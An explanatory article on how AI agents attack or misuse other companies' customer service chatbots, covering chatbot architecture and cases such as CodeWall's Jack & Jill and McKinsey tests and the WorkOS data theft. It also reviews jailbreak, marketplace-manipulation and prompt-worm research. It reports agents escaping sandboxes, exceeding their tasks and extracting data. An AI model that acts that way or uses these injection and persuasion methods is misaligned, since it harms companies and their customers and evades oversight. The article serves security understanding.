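# Unauthorised access by AI agents to other companies' customer service chatbots, and how such chatbots are secured

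## How a customer service chatbot is built and what taking it over means

A customer service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers and often acts for them, for example by looking up an order or changing a delivery address. Older chatbots followed fixed scripts, but newer ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue the text it is given. This lets customers write to them in ordinary language, but it also means strangers can sometimes persuade them to do things they shouldn't.

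An AI agent is a language model that someone has given a goal and a set of tools, and that chooses its own steps towards the goal. An agent can message a chatbot as easily as a person can, and can do so thousands of times, so whether an outside agent could "take over" a company's chatbot is a practical question. People use the phrase loosely, for anything from getting a burrito company's chatbot to write computer code for free to stealing the passwords to a customer database. Telling such cases apart requires some knowledge of how a chatbot is built.

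### One message, from the chat window to the reply

Suppose a customer of an online shop types "where is my order?" into the shop's chatbot. The shop is the deploying company, the one that offers the chatbot to its customers. It has usually not built the whole chatbot itself. A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, whose chatbot became briefly famous in 2023, had a fairly typical arrangement. According to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*, the chatbot ran on a product from Fullpath, a firm that sells software to car dealers. Fullpath's product used a model from OpenAI and was linked to the dealership's own systems. Products differ in detail, but the customer's message generally takes the following route.

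A conversation starts in the chat window, which runs in the customer's browser or in a messaging app and is under the customer's control. However the shop designs the window, anyone who works out how it communicates with the server can send messages from their own program. The only credential here is the customer's, which is a logged-in session or, for an anonymous visitor, a number that identifies the conversation. Many shops leave the chat open to anonymous visitors because a login would put shoppers off.

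The message then reaches the chatbot platform, the product or service the deploying company uses to build and run its chatbot. The supplier controls the servers and the shop controls the settings. One platform may serve many companies. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used its chatbots, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). The platform also tends to store the valuable credentials. These include the key that identifies the account paying for the model, and access tokens, which let one system act in another without a password.

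Next, the platform places the system prompt in front of the customer's message. The system prompt contains the shop's standing instructions, such as to discuss only orders and products and never to promise a discount. The customer does not see it. The shop writes it or adapts a template from the supplier. The model usually follows the system prompt, but the prompt cannot enforce anything and carries no credentials.

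The platform may also search the shop's documents for relevant passages, such as the delivery policy, and add them to the text. It uses its own permission to read the document store. The shop chooses the documents but may not have written them all, since product reviews come from customers and descriptions from manufacturers. The shop may also not know its own documents well. In CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), customer service specialist Andrew Moorhouse described a bank with 15,000 articles in its knowledge base. The bank took 50 of its best service staff off their normal work for three months to rewrite the answers.

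All of this goes to the model as one long text, sent with the platform's or the shop's key. The model's supplier controls the model and its training. The deploying company pays per token (a word or fragment of a word), either directly or through the platform. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool.

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as an order lookup or a password reset. The model writes out the function's name and the details, such as an order number, and ordinary software belonging to the platform or the shop carries out the request, so the model never opens the order database itself. If that software uses the credentials of the customer's own session, the lookup can return only that customer's orders. If it uses a service account that can read every order in the shop, customers' privacy depends on whatever check the programmers wrote into the lookup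 or, if they wrote none, on the model requesting only that customer's orders.

The lookup result goes back to the model as more text. The model then writes a reply, such as "your parcel left the depot on Tuesday", and the platform passes it to the chat window under the shop's name without needing a new credential.

### Instructions and data in the same text

The weak point is that the model receives the shop's instructions, the retrieved documents and the stranger's message together. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared this with the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Telephone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases have a related weakness,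 in which an attacker enters commands in a field meant for data.

Language models have no separate channel for commands. Their suppliers can block a particular trick once somebody has found it, but no general safeguard is possible with today's models, according to *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, also on Schneier on Security. This strong claim concerns what a model can be made to write. The actions its output can trigger depend on the tools and credentials it has access to.

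Several terms for these attacks overlap in everyday use, and it helps to fix them with a shop's chatbot in mind.

- **Direct prompt injection** is text sent by the chatbot's user that makes it depart from the deploying company's instructions. A customer claims to be the shop's manager, and the chatbot quotes him a staff price.
- **Indirect prompt injection** consists of instructions hidden in material that the chatbot reads. Someone plants an instruction in a review of a kettle, and the chatbot sends the next person who asks about kettles to a rival shop.
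- A **jailbreak** is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A shop's chatbot explains where to obtain dangerous chemicals.
- A **confused deputy** is a program with legitimate powers that someone induces to use them for a person who lacks them. A customer types in a stranger's order number, and the chatbot gives out the stranger's address.
- **Tenant isolation** means keeping apart the data and running code of customers or chatbots that share a platform. A shoe shop and a pharmacy rent chatbots from the same supplier, and nothing typed into the first can reach the conversations of the second.

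In an indirect injection, the person chatting has done nothing wrong and may well be the victim. Azizi Search's *Prompt injection* describes the version in which the planted text is on a web page. According to the same article, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance, put prompt injection at the top of its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models.

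The term "jailbreak" causes the most confusion. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* applies it to any prompt that gets a model to disregard its safeguards, including those in the system prompt, and CX Foundation uses it for a restaurant chatbot that answers coding questions. Under the narrower definition used here, the coding case is at most a direct prompt injection, because the developers of language models allow them to write code and only the restaurant objects.

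The confused deputy problem, a term older than language models, can occur without prompt injection. For example, the customer with the stranger's order number may have phrased the request innocently.

### Four degrees of misuse

The mildest misuse is getting a chatbot to do unrelated work at the company's expense. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, estimated the cost in a report in the trade publication CIO, which SoylentNews quoted. He said a question about an order uses some 200 to 300 tokens and a simple coding request more than 2,000, so a coding session costs roughly ten times as much.

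The best-known example, and the least certain, is a March 2026 LinkedIn post that appeared to show Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, answering coding questions. CX Foundation took the post as genuine and wrote that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. The post came from the chief executive of Docket, a company that CX Foundation's own article lists among the sellers of chatbot testing. According to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, Chipotle's spokeswoman, Sally Evans, told CIO that somebody had doctored the image and that "Pepper neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". A nearly identical story about McDonald's seems to have been a hoax. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence for it.

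Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports a more elaborate case that conflicts with Chipotle's denial. A developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Pepper's chat function communicated with its server. Another, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an AI coding program, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. According to Gizmodo, Chipotle quickly changed its product to block this. Published code that others can try is better evidence than a screenshot, and a company has little reason to close a hole that does not exist. But Gizmodo's article includes no test of its own and no comment from Chipotle. The LinkedIn image is therefore only a viral post, and ChipotlAI Max is a reported case that the company's earlier statement contradicts.

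Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is a better-documented example. Fast Company reports that users got general-purpose answers from it between late 2025 and early 2026, and cites researchers at Lasso Security on the processing costs. An industry analyst could still show CX Foundation an off-topic exchange with Rufus in March 2026.

A second degree of misuse is steering what the chatbot says about the company or its prices. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel firm DPD trying to find a missing parcel, asked its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was, and it did both. DPD acknowledged that the exchange came from its chatbot, TechInformed reported. The company blamed an error after a system update and said that it had disabled the AI element immediately, according to Fortune (2024). The statement did not explain what the update had changed. Presumably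 it had removed some restriction that would have stopped Beauchamp's requests, but that is a guess.

The Chevrolet episode, in December 2023, involved both of these degrees. Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed that the Watsonville dealership's chatbot was labelled "powered by ChatGPT" and got it to write a Python script. Colin Fraser posed as a manager and got the chatbot to cut the price of a used car from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a weekend at a resort, The Decoder reported. Chris Bakke got it to offer him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to describe the offer as legally binding. Futurism noted that the offer was not binding, and the dealership did not honour it.

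Horwitz recognised the chatbot as Fullpath's, and his team shut it down on that dealer's site. He also conceded that anyone who wants a chatbot to do "silly tricks" can manage it. His account confirms that the episode happened, but not that every screenshot is genuine. When The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbots about a day later, they refused to answer irrelevant questions, and the magazine could not prove that the images were genuine.

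Horwitz's main defence was that the chatbot had mostly resisted the attempts to misuse it, and Business Insider found many refusals in the logs it reviewed, which were only some of the total. The Autopian put the number of attempts that weekend at more than 3,000. A handful of successes out of thousands is a decent record against casual users, but it is less reassuring against an AI agent, which can keep rephrasing a request for as long as somebody pays to run it.

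Horwitz also said that the chatbot had disclosed no confidential data, and the reports contain nothing to the contrary. A penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses) wrote in TechTarget that he was at first unimpressed by the one-dollar car offer because no dealer would honour it, but that his opinion of such attacks had since "changed dramatically".

The consequences become serious at the third degree, where the chatbot misuses its tools, for example by refunding an order that nobody returned or changing the email address on another person's account. Here the confused deputy does real harm, because the software behind the chatbot carries out the request with the company's authority. Even an apparently harmless chatbot can have such powers. Chipotle's Pepper already handled payment information and the login to the chain's loyalty programme when the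 company introduced it in 2020, according to Marketing Dive. The accounts of the coding episode mention no misuse of either.

The fourth degree is control of the software or credentials behind the chatbot. An attacker who has this no longer needs to manipulate the model. AI Magazine (2025) describes how two researchers examined Olivia, a chatbot that McDonald's used for hiring and that is built similarly to a customer service chatbot. They first tried prompt injection, which failed. They then found a login link for staff of the supplier, Paradox.ai, and tried some common usernames and passwords. Within 30 minutes they had full access to the application data, without first gaining any of the milder degrees of control.

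### Who is writing to the chatbot

Most of the people in these episodes typed their own messages. In a second kind of attack, a person gives an AI agent a goal, such as "get me the staff discount", and the agent works out what to write and keeps trying. ChipotlAI Max, if it worked as Gizmodo describes, comes close to this. Dezendorf decided to exploit Pepper, and the coding program then generated the traffic. It is an unusual example, though, because the program was using Pepper as its own language model and did not need to trick it at every turn.

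The third kind is an AI agent that does this without being asked. Its owner gives it a legitimate task, such as getting a refund for a late parcel, and the agent uses a forbidden method the owner didn't intend, perhaps posing as an employee of the shop. Companies worry about agents exceeding their instructions. *AI agents are going rogue* (Kell, 2026) reports that Cisco, Intuit, Workday and ServiceNow are building layers of oversight to monitor and contain agents. This shows concern about agents in general, but it isn't evidence that customers' agents are attacking chatbots.

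The shop may not be able to tell these three apart, because each can send the same text. The difference matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide who is responsible for the damage.

An AI agent that uses a customer service chatbot is not necessarily attacking it. Suppose a customer asks her AI agent to find out where her parcel is, and the agent asks the shop's chatbot, using her order number and login. The chatbot follows its instructions, the lookup returns only her order, and the shop pays for the kind of conversation it set up the chatbot to have. The agent gets only the information she could have got by asking the chatbot herself. The shop may still dislike automated visitors, and its terms of use may forbid them. The law might then count the visit as unauthorised access, but that is a separate question from whether anyone has taken over the chatbot.

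The agent might instead get one digit of the order number wrong and receive a stranger's address from the chatbot. The question is still ordinary, and neither the customer nor her agent means any harm. The chatbot has still misused a tool, and the fault is in the lookup, which didn't check whose order it was.

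## Reported cases of AI agents reaching other companies' chatbots

The fullest account of an AI agent attacking another company's chatbot comes from CodeWall, a start-up that sells an AI agent for security testing. The agent searches a company's systems for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. In March 2026 CodeWall published accounts of two tests, one against a recruiting platform and the other against the consultancy McKinsey.

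### The test of Jack & Jill

Jack & Jill is a London start-up that matches job candidates with employers. Candidates talk to Jack, a voice chatbot that reviews their CVs and suggests jobs. Like a shop's chatbot, Jack talks to strangers on a company's behalf. Employers use a second chatbot, Jill, to search for candidates and manage hiring. Candidates and employers log in separately, and an employer needs a corporate Google or Microsoft account.

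According to CodeWall's *AI vs AI*, the agent found four flaws in the software around the two chatbots:

- A tool for improving CVs would fetch any secure web address that a visitor gave it, including the platform's own internal pages. This exposed the technical documentation of the platform's servers and the settings of its login service.
- The login service still had a test mode switched on, which let people log in under an email address they did not own.
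- The step that makes a user the administrator of an employer's account checked that the user had logged in, but not that they had logged in as an employer.
- The platform worked out which company a user belonged to from the last part of their email address, and never checked that the company had let them in.

None of these flaws is much use alone. The last, for instance, is harmless if the login service verifies email addresses, but in test mode it didn't. The agent made up an address at CodeWall's own domain, logged in and got into the account CodeWall already had on the platform. After the onboarding step, it was an administrator. It could read the team's names and email addresses and the signed contract with Jack & Jill, edit or delete job adverts, and use the company's AI assistant, which had access to information about jobs and candidates. CodeWall rated the combined flaw 9.8 out of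 10 on CVSS, a standard scale of severity.

This failure of tenant isolation gave the agent access to an employer's account and the assistant inside it, but not to the platform's servers. CodeWall says the same steps would have worked against any of the platform's clients, which include Anthropic and Stripe. That is plausible, since the method does not seem to depend on whose address the agent invented, but CodeWall reports entering only its own account.

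CodeWall also argues that a human tester might have seen the last flaw and moved on, whereas the agent connected it with the test mode. This may be true, but CodeWall reports no human test of the same platform for comparison.

The conversation with Jack did not depend on any of this. The platform gave credentials for joining a voice session to anyone who requested them, without a login. CodeWall says that its agent decided by itself to join a session using synthetic speech. Over 28 rounds of conversation, the agent started as an ordinary candidate and then asked about Jack's tools. In the last rounds it tried to extract the system prompt and get past Jack's guardrails, the training, instructions and filters meant to keep a chatbot within its role.

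CodeWall reports that the guardrails held. When the agent asked Jack to complete a sentence about Jack's instructions, Jack declined and compared them to KFC's secret recipe. The agent also posed as Donald Trump, claimed to have just bought the company for $500 million, and asked for all the candidate data. Jack addressed the agent as "Mr. President" and referred it to the humans in charge, without handing over any data. CodeWall takes this as a sign that Jack believed the claim, but Jack could equally have been playing along. When the agent posed as a TechCrunch journalist, Jack confirmed that the company had raised $20 million, a figure already in the question, and claimed to have read everything the journalist had ever written.

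Twenty-eight rounds are not many, and a more persistent agent might have got further with Jack. The experiments in which one model manipulates another better show how much persistence helps. The guardrails did not address the more serious problem, which is that an intruder with an administrator's login can read the contract without asking a chatbot for it.

All of this comes from CodeWall, which ends its post with an appeal for customers. According to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump*, nobody had published an independent verification. CodeWall writes that the agent assembled the takeover within an hour and then turned to the voice chatbot. But in the post's timeline, the test begins on 28 February, the voice findings appear on 1 March and the takeover is confirmed only on 5 March. The hour may refer to something narrower than the whole test,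 but CodeWall doesn't explain the difference. It says that it told Jack & Jill's chief executive on 5 March and that the company fixed the flaws within an hour.

CodeWall's claim that the agent acted "unprompted" also needs some care. People at CodeWall had told it to look for weaknesses in the platform, which included the voice chatbot. The agent seems to have come up with the synthetic voice itself, but CodeWall chose the target and the purpose.

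### McKinsey's internal assistant

CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its agent suggested McKinsey as the target of the test, citing the firm's public policy on reporting security flaws and recent updates to Lilli, McKinsey's AI assistant. CodeWall then set the agent to work. McKinsey's own staff use Lilli to search the firm's research and analyse documents, so it is not a customer service chatbot, but it has similar parts, including system prompts and a document store.

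The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests, and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database and was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands as data. The programmers had protected the contents of each search but not the field names. According to CodeWall, McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in over two years of operation.

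CodeWall says that within two hours its agent could read and change the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in tokens.

McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database, so an intruder who could write to it could have changed Lilli's instructions without sending it a message. The intruder could, for example, have removed restrictions or planted bad advice in Lilli's answers to consultants. CodeWall says an attacker could have done this but does not claim to have done it.

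McKinsey told The Register that it had fixed the problems within hours, according to D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. The firm also said that an outside forensic investigation had found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey thereby confirmed that there were flaws, but its reply is hard to reconcile with the impression that CodeWall's figures give.

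The security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, thinks that both sides could be right. He distinguishes between data that an intruder could have reached, data they opened and data they provably took, and he criticises CodeWall for blurring the three. The 46.5 million messages may have been retrieved by the agent, or the figure may only be a count of rows in the database. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof that would settle this. McKinsey's investigators were looking for signs of actual access.

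CodeWall says in its closing note that it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, which fits Kiledjian's reading. It also writes that the agent could read individual employees' search histories and that these revealed what people were working on. This fits less well, because a consultant's searches might easily reveal a client's name. McKinsey's statement, at least as D'Angelo reports it, covers only client information and leaves open what staff information the agent saw.

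Kiledjian also wants more detail before he believes the two-hour figure, because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow. He rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, since that depends on what a company records. He adds that a policy inviting people to report flaws does not necessarily permit them to explore a live database. Kiledjian had no inside knowledge of the test and presents all this as opinion. He and D'Angelo both see the Lilli case as a failure of ordinary application security rather than manipulation of a model, and the account takeover at Jack & Jill fits the same description.

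### WorkOS, where no chatbot was involved

In October 2026 an AI agent took customer data from WorkOS, a company that supplies login and user management software to other businesses. The company's first statement, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported unauthorised access to an internal tool used by its sales and customer-facing teams. A week after the discovery, its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the source as a security researcher whose AI agent had escaped its testing environment.

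The researcher had been evaluating ARTEX, a program that uses AI agents for penetration testing. A GitHub user published it in July 2026. WorkOS says the agent's contact with its systems was unintended, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

WorkOS acknowledged several weaknesses of its own. The tool ran on an older platform without the company's newer protections. It was meant for staff, but anyone on the internet could reach it. It accepted a predictable credential that developers were supposed to use only on their own machines. Nothing limited how many records a visitor could retrieve, and the monitoring system raised no alarm.

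Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October and the bulk retrieval to 30 October. That day, WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer records, traced them to the tool and closed it to the public. The agent had finished downloading the data by then, according to the Hungarian news site Origo. The data included customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and details of sales conversations and exchanges with customer support.

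A company might well let a customer service chatbot consult records like these. At WorkOS, the agent reached them directly, so even a chatbot that refused every improper request would not have stopped it.

The attribution to the researcher is fairly well supported, because an independent forensic firm compared the times and requests in the researcher's records with WorkOS's own logs, according to menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS*. The rest of the account relies more on the researcher, who says that the escape was an accident and that they deleted the data without sharing it. Nobody has published how the agent got out.

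The incident looked like an ordinary break-in until the researcher came forward. On 4 November, an article about hackers who use AI tools, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026), grouped it with other companies' breaches. WorkOS learned only from the researcher that the intrusion was supposedly a mistake.

### Agents that nobody had sent to a chatbot

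In September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was meant to be offline during training sent another company's chatbot at least 20 questions, including "What is the capital of France", according to Lynn Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. The agent used the chatbot without permission but did not take control of it.

It is also the only case here in which an agent contacted another company's chatbot without anyone directing it at that company. If the researcher is right, the agent at WorkOS also left its test environment, but it reached an internal tool.

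Later reports about AI agents mostly concern deliberate attacks, and the attackers got in by routes other than chatbots. In late October 2026, a breach at Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain companies, exposed customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords). The attacker used ARTEX and got in through a monitoring tool that still had its default administrator password, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). From there the attacker obtained credentials for the company's production systems.

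An attacker used ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude model in a campaign against South Korean financial firms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, two of the entry points were a service brokers use to check the progress of loans and a system for employees' mobile work. As far as the article shows, neither was a chatbot.

Help Net Security describes several more campaigns with ARTEX. In one, agents searched GitHub for passwords and keys that developers had published by mistake, then used them to get into companies' cloud accounts. In another, a group linked to China targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human operator steering the agents at the important points. Google's researchers expected attacks with little or no human involvement to begin within one to three months. They were referring to break-ins in general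 and did not mention chatbots.

None of these reports shows an AI agent taking over an unrelated company's customer service chatbot without being asked to, but it may have happened unnoticed. WorkOS took five days to discover an intruder in its customer records, and noticed only because of the large number of queries. An agent that talked a shop's chatbot into one undeserved refund would leave a single odd conversation among thousands, and the shop might never read it.

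## Experiments in which one language model manipulates another

CodeWall's agent talked to Jack for 28 rounds without getting past its guardrails. Researchers have run thousands of similar conversations in laboratories, choosing both the attacker and the target, and their attackers have often done better.

### How an automated attacker works

An automated attacker consists of a language model, a goal and some way of measuring progress. It sends the target a message, reads the reply, judges whether the reply brings it closer to the goal, and adjusts its next message. Even a refusal can help, since it may show which part of the request triggered it. The loop runs until the attacker succeeds or reaches a limit on turns or spending.

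Judging whether an attack is making progress is difficult. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks, including PAIR, in which one model rewrites the messages and another grades the replies. Using a second model as a judge adds to the cost. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes an attacker that judges its own success and ends the conversation when it decides it has succeeded.

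It may be easier to judge whether an attack has succeeded when the target is a customer service chatbot. An attacker that wants a refund only has to check whether it arrived, whereas one that wants instructions for making a poison has to assess whether the answer is any good.

### Four attackers and nine targets

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) describes an experiment in which four reasoning models attacked nine target models. A reasoning model works through a problem in notes before it answers, and the target never sees these notes. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

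The researchers used Grok 3 to generate 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, drugs and weapons, and checked them by hand. They put each request into the attacker's instructions, along with advice on persuasion and handling refusals. Each attacker then talked to each target for ten turns, without human help. This produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Gemini and Grok were also among the targets, so they graded some of their own answers. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their averages agreed closely with those of the models. Checking whether such instructions would really work was harder, and the team could do so for only some of them.

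The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received a 5 at least once across 36 pairings of attacker and target. The share of individual replies that scored a 5 was much lower, ranging across the seven categories from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. These percentages understate how effective the attacks were, because an attack needs only one such reply to succeed and several attackers stopped pressing after they got it. The success rate per conversation lies between these percentages and 97.14%.

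Among the target models, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-scoring answer to 63 of the 70 requests, GPT-4o to 43, o4-mini to 24 and Claude 4 Sonnet to two. So which model a company deploys matters a great deal, at least for this kind of attack.

The attackers also differed. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with 63 requests and Grok 3 Mini with 61, but Qwen3 235B succeeded with only nine. Qwen3 kept revealing its plans to the target, and sometimes mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had achieved a jailbreak and withdrew on ethical grounds, while Grok 3 Mini asked for more.

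When the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly, the average score was below 0.5, so the conversation clearly made a difference. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as an attacker on some of the requests, only four of 900 replies scored a 5. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. This may be right, but they tested only one non-reasoning attacker, and Qwen3's failure shows that reasoning isn't sufficient.

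The word "autonomous" in the title also needs a qualification. The attacking models ran the conversations alone, but the researchers gave them the goal and suggested most of the tactics they used, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose. When given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the models did not seem able to do it.

### Newer models, and the trouble with scoring

Several 2026 studies have tested attacks on newer models, but they use different attackers, requests and scoring, so they are not replications of Hagendorff's experiment. *SEMA-Auto* reports that its attacker succeeded at the first attempt 59.6% of the time, on average, against GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *ICON* (2026) reports a success rate of about 97% for another automated attack on Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Newer models are evidently not immune, although one of the four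 models in *SEMA-Auto*'s average could resist as well as Claude 4 Sonnet did.

Nguyen and colleagues ran their eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in different ways, so the two figures above don't establish that *ICON*'s attack is the stronger. One of the eight attacks translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when the team counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Often the target had only translated the request back into English.

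One possible reason long conversations work is that models have had little practice with requests that become harmful only gradually. The training examples that teach a model to refuse are mostly short, single exchanges, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks.

### Agents that buy from and sell to one another

A shop can lose money without anyone jailbreaking its chatbot, because a model has no general reason to refuse discounts. Experiments with buying and selling are therefore closer to the shop's problem than jailbreak experiments are.

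In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, where some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for invented Mexican restaurants and contractors. A customer's agent had to get everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. It searched for suitable businesses, asked about prices and amenities, and paid for one of the offers it received.

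The researchers tested manipulation by putting misleading text into a business's description, which the customers' agents read. They tried fake awards, fake reviews and false warnings about competitors' hygiene. They also tried two prompt injections, a simple one and a stronger one framed as an emergency. They used honest descriptions for comparison.

GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did worst, sending all their payments to the manipulative business under prompt injection, according to Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace*. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid that business more in response to fake awards and reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics but was vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet resisted nearly all the tactics, though the paper gives its version as 4.5 and the blog post gives it as 4.

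All the models took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, so a seller could exploit them without lying, by replying first. This gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some tests. An agent that recognises a fake award may therefore still overpay a restaurant that replies quickly.

*Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (OECD, 2025) describes an experiment that used simulated money. It classes the findings as background information because they documented no harm to anyone.

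In this market, businesses manipulated customers' agents, but a company with a chatbot worries that customers' agents will manipulate it. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, using a smaller market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans and valued them at $4 each. The buyer had $30 and valued them at $8 each, so both gained from any price in between. They had five turns to agree or walk away.

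In 1,000 rounds of ordinary bargaining between two copies of GPT-5, neither copy accepted a price at which it would lose money. The researchers then used a language model to invent about 30,000 bargaining tactics, roughly 12 from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles. Buyers using these tactics cited made-up trade rules, emergencies or limits in their payment software. Some sellers then accepted less than $4 a bean, the price below which they lost money. One made-up rule capped the price at $2, so a seller who sold all ten beans would lose $20.

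Huang and colleagues suspect that such tactics work because safety training concentrates on tricks that fool people, and few people would fall for these. This is a plausible hypothesis, but a shop could prevent the losses without knowing whether it is true. Ordinary software that rejects any sale below $4 would have stopped every one of them, whatever the buyer told the seller.

### Instructions that spread from one model to the next

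Huang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a single malicious message passed through more than 100 agents in a network and circulated for over 12 minutes. Research on self-spreading instructions goes back to 2024.

That year, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a test with email assistants. An assistant received a message with hidden instructions to copy those same instructions into its own emails and to add private information. The assistant stored the message and later retrieved it while writing to someone else, passing the instructions on to another assistant. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five of the generated emails compromised a new assistant.

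Nobody had to open an attachment or follow a link, but the assistants had to store, retrieve and process the emails automatically. The researchers tested this in a controlled setting and did not observe a worm spreading on the public email system. Later in 2024, *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, showed that instructions could also copy themselves among agents working together on a task, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

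Researchers have since found other ways for one model to manipulate another. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which instructions spread between coding assistants through stored program code. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of injecting instructions into a six-agent system built for the study to resemble one in commercial use. The injections succeeded 31.2% of the time at first and 4.2% after four changes to the system's architecture.

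*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to find ways of breaking into each new machine, so it does not depend on persuading another model. In a test on a contained network, the worm exploited three flaws that had become public only after its model was trained.

A customer service chatbot can pass on instructions only if another model reads what it writes or stores. For example, a shop might save each chat as a support ticket, and a second assistant might summarise the tickets for staff. At a success rate of 4.2%, most attempts to plant an instruction this way would fail, but an attacker could keep trying.

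### The arithmetic of persistence

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| Number of attempts | 0.1% chance per attempt | 1% chance per attempt | 10% chance per attempt |
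|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If half of all shops had a chatbot that never gave way and the other half had one that gave way 2% of the time, the average would still be 1%, and 20 attempts on a shop picked at random would succeed about 17% of the time, almost as before. But 1,000 attempts would succeed only half the time, because repetition doesn't help against a chatbot that never gives way. The formula is therefore least reliable for large numbers of attempts, where its results are most alarming.

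Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, 100 times each without changing the wording. In their main test, with one attempt per request, the stricter judge had counted no successes. With 100 attempts, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. This result fits the formula if each attempt had about a 0.7% chance of success, but it fits equally well if 25 of the requests were fairly easy and the other 25 were impossible.

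Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly reports a success in 1% of answers has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers.

Attempts within one conversation are probably even less independent, because the target can see the earlier ones. In *PsychJail* (2026), most of the successful attacks worked within the first one or two turns. Hagendorff and colleagues found no better results when they allowed more than ten turns, although they assume elsewhere in the paper that longer conversations might help. This suggests that an attacker often does better to start a new conversation than to prolong an old one. But an attacker that learns from its failures may do better than the formula predicts.

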